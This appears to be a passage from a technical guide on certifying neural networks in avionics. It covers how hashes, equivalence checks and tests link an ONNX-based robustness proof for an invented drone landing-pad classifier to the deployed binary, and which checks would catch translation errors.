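A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's bytes. SHA-256, a common method, always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. Nobody knows how to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. If the verifier and the code generator log the same hash for the files they loaded, both tools started from the same bytes.

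Comparing file hashes rules out the common mistake of verifying one version of a file and shipping another. But it doesn't detect a parser that ignores the slope of a leaky ReLU, because the parser doesn't change the file.

| | Same function | Different function |
|---|---|---|
| Same hash | Two tools read the file correctly | One tool ignores an attribute |
| Different hash | A new export changes only names or metadata | A new export drops an attribute |

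Two exports of the same network commonly have different hashes but describe the same function. ONNX files record the exporter's version, so a PyTorch update can change the hash even if every operator and weight stays the same. To find out whether a change is harmless, the team can remove the metadata from both files, rename the tensors in a fixed order, and compare the remaining graphs and weights. If these are identical and the opsets match, the files describe the same function. If they differ, the functions may still be equal, but the team has to test or prove it.

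An ONNX model with weights stored separately needs a hash for each file. ONNX publishes SHA-256 checksums for its software package. These help a team confirm which tool it installed, but they don't cover model files.

Hashes can also help to show where a binary came from. If a second engineer rebuilds the program from the recorded source code, compiler and settings, and gets the same hash, the record is complete enough to reproduce the binary. Matching hashes don't rule out an error in the code generator, because the error would appear in both builds.

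EASA includes reproducibility in CM-01. Its suggested means of compliance lists datasets and the tools that transform data, but not exporters, simplifiers or compilers. IMP-04 covers the tools that transform the model, so a team should keep those tools under the same version control as its data tools.

### Three ways to connect the proof to the product

Valot and colleagues write that conventional avionics teams verify requirements on the target system unless they can justify using a result from another environment. A proof about h always needs such a justification. The team can organise that justification in three ways.

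A team can treat the ONNX file as the reference and derive from it both h, the function the verifier analyses, and d, the function the product runs. Errors in the exporter then can't cause a false proof, because the verifier and the product both start from the exported function g. They can still make the product differ from the network the team trained and tested, so the team has to compare f with g or repeat its accuracy tests on the exported file. The proof also depends on the parser, the code generator and the compiler, and on how each tool interprets any operator that ONNX doesn't define precisely.

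Another option is to extract a representation from the deployed code and verify that representation. Suppose a code generator turns a leaky ReLU into max(0, x). The extracted network also computes max(0, x), so a proof that its output is never negative holds for the deployed code. The deployed code still differs from the network the team trained, but the team can investigate that difference separately with accuracy tests.

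Extraction is difficult in practice because either the tool has to recover layers from loops and memory operations, or the verifier has to analyse the program directly. A team that starts from C source code still has to trust the compiler, and a team that starts from the binary has to trust the extraction tool's model of the processor. For a product that runs ONNX Runtime, the graph saved after rewriting is a practical compromise, although the proof then relies on the runtime's code for each operator.

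The team can also keep separate conversions and prove that their results agree. For example, it could export the network to ONNX for the verifier and compile it directly from PyTorch for the product. An error in either conversion should make the proof fail, but an error made before the two routes separate, such as a wrongly rewritten condition in the Python code, affects both and goes undetected.

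| Approach | What can still cause a false proof |
|---|---|
| ONNX file as the reference | Parser, code generator, compiler |
| Representation extracted from the deployed code | Extraction tool, and the compiler if extraction starts from source code |
| Separate conversions with a proof of agreement | Equivalence checker, its parsers, and any step after the versions it compared |

All three also rely on the verifier's reasoning and on the processor. The ONNX route suits a team that already generates its code from an ONNX file. Extraction is most attractive for small networks with simple generated code. Separate conversions make sense when the product's compiler doesn't read ONNX, but current equivalence checkers can only handle networks of limited size.

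### A record from trained model to binary

An invented example shows what a complete record could look like. A drone carries a small classifier that decides from a greyscale image whether a landing pad is clear or blocked. The network receives pixels between 0 and 1, and its first layer normalises them by subtracting 0.5 and dividing by 0.25. It also contains a convolution, batch normalisation, a ReLU, average pooling that counts the padding, and a linear layer that outputs two scores. If the image's mean brightness is below 0.2, as it is at night, the model doubles every pixel before normalising.

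The team chose 50 daylight photographs of blocked pads and wants to prove that changing each pixel by up to 0.01 never makes the product classify the pad as clear. It uses the ONNX file as the reference.

The team's verifier can't read the If operator that represents the night-time branch. All 50 photographs have a mean brightness of at least 0.32, and changing each pixel by at most 0.01 changes the mean by at most 0.01. The mean therefore stays at or above 0.31 throughout every region, where the network always takes the daylight branch. The team replaces the If operator with the daylight branch in the file for the verifier and generates the product's code from the complete file.

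This table identifies the artefacts. The hashes are shortened to four digits here, but a real record needs all 64.

| Artefact | Hash | Settings and changes |
|---|---|---|
| Model source and trained weights | 7c41, e09b | PyTorch 2.11, evaluation mode |
| `pad.onnx` and its weight file | 52d8, b6f3 | Current exporter, opset 20, If operator present |
| `pad_day.onnx` | 19ae | Opset 20, daylight branch only, batch normalisation folded into the convolution |
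| Archive of 50 queries | 84c7 | VNN-LIB 2.0, original pixel values, radius 0.01, required lead 0.10 |
| Verifier log | d325 | Tool version, options, and hashes of the network and query it loaded |
| `pad.c` | f60b | Generated from `pad.onnx`, 32-bit floating point, fixed order of addition |
| `pad.bin` | 2a97 | Compiler version, optimisation off, target processor |

The verifier's internal representation h has no hash, because the tool builds it in memory and then discards it. Someone can repeat the run using the log, the tool version and the options, but evidence of what the parser built has to come from the checks.

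| Link | Check and result | What the team still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model to `pad.onnx` | 10,000 photographs, 2,000 of them taken at night, with ONNX Runtime's rewrites off. Largest difference 0.000002 | Untested inputs behave similarly |
| Photographs to queries | The centre of each region gives the original scores, and each interval is 0.02 wide except where clipped | The radius represents the changes that matter in service |
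| `pad.onnx` to `pad_day.onnx` | Mean brightness is at least 0.31. An equivalence checker proves a difference of at most 0.001 in each region | The checker reads both files correctly |
| `pad_day.onnx` to h | 200 point queries agree with ONNX Runtime | The parser is also right on other inputs |
| h to verdict | 46 results of "holds", 4 of "unknown" | The verifier's reasoning is sound |
| `pad.onnx` to `pad.c` | All 10,000 outputs agree within 0.000002. A rounding analysis gives a bound of 0.002 in each region | The generated code follows the operator definitions used in the analysis |
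| `pad.c` to `pad.bin` | A second build has the same hash. Test outputs on the target match a reference run of the C code | The compiler preserves the code's order of operations, and the processor follows the specified arithmetic |
| `pad.bin` to the installed product | The hash read from the drone matches. 500 camera frames give the expected scores | Other drones have the same configuration |

The team can now apply the margin argument. The difference between the simplified and complete ONNX files is at most 0.001, and rounding in the C code adds at most 0.002. Together they give ε = 0.003. The verifier proved a lead of at least 0.10 for the "blocked" score, so the lead in the deployed code is at least

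0.10 − 2 × 0.003 = 0.094.

This conclusion applies to 46 of the 50 regions and depends on the assumptions in the last column. The four "unknown" results give no guarantee. The record contains tests of night-time images but no proof about them.

Much of the remaining risk is in the components that the team has only tested, such as the parser and the code generator. A second parser or a review of the generated C code would probably strengthen the evidence more than another thousand photographs of the same landing pads.

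### Which checks would have caught a translation error

Model translation can drop an attribute such as `count_include_pad`, so that average pooling no longer counts the padding. The check that catches this depends on which step dropped the attribute.

If the exporter drops the attribute, comparing the trained model with `pad.onnx` reveals the mistake as long as the test images produce non-zero values at the edge. The later comparisons pass because they start from the faulty file. The proof may be correct for the product, but the product no longer computes the function the team trained.

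If the verifier's parser drops the attribute, the point queries can reveal the error, but comparing the trained model with `pad.onnx` can't, because that comparison doesn't involve the verifier. If the code generator drops it, only the comparisons that run the generated code can reveal the error. A second build wouldn't expose it, because it would reproduce the faulty binary with a matching hash.

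A frozen branch is harder to notice from the proof. Suppose an engineer selects PyTorch's older exporter and traces the model on a daylight photograph. The exported file then never brightens dark images. The 2,000 night-time photographs in the first comparison would reveal this, but daylight photographs alone would not. Every later check except perhaps the one with camera frames would pass, and the 46 proofs would still be correct because they concern only daylight. A reviewer might also notice that `pad.onnx` contains no If operator, although the record describes how the team replaced one.

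Measuring how much of the program the tests execute wouldn't reveal the missing branch either, because the branch isn't in the generated code and so can't be counted as unexecuted. Bezzecchi and colleagues also point out that a single test can achieve 100% structural coverage of a neural network, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree.

Normalisation can go wrong in several places, and no single check covers them all:

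| Mistake | Check that can reveal it | Check that would miss it |
|---|---|---|
| The query's radius is 0.0025 instead of 0.01 | Width of the intervals | Scores at the centre of the region |
| The simplifier uses the wrong ε when it folds batch normalisation | Equivalence of the two ONNX files | Point queries against `pad_day.onnx` |
| The camera software normalises the image before the network does so again | Camera frames through the whole product | Tests that pass prepared pixels directly to `pad.bin` |

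The last mistake can make the product give a wrong result even when the verifier, the code generator and the binary are all correct. The usual comparisons don't detect it because they give each version an image that has already been prepared.

The record also shows what to repeat after a change. If the team turns on compiler optimisation, the hash of `pad.bin` changes and the compiler may reorder the sums. The proof about h still holds, but the team has to repeat the rounding analysis and the tests on the target before applying the proof to the new binary. If the team retrains the network, it has to repeat every check. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA expects an impact analysis for any change to the platform that runs the network or to the development environment, and an earlier certification doesn't carry over automatically.
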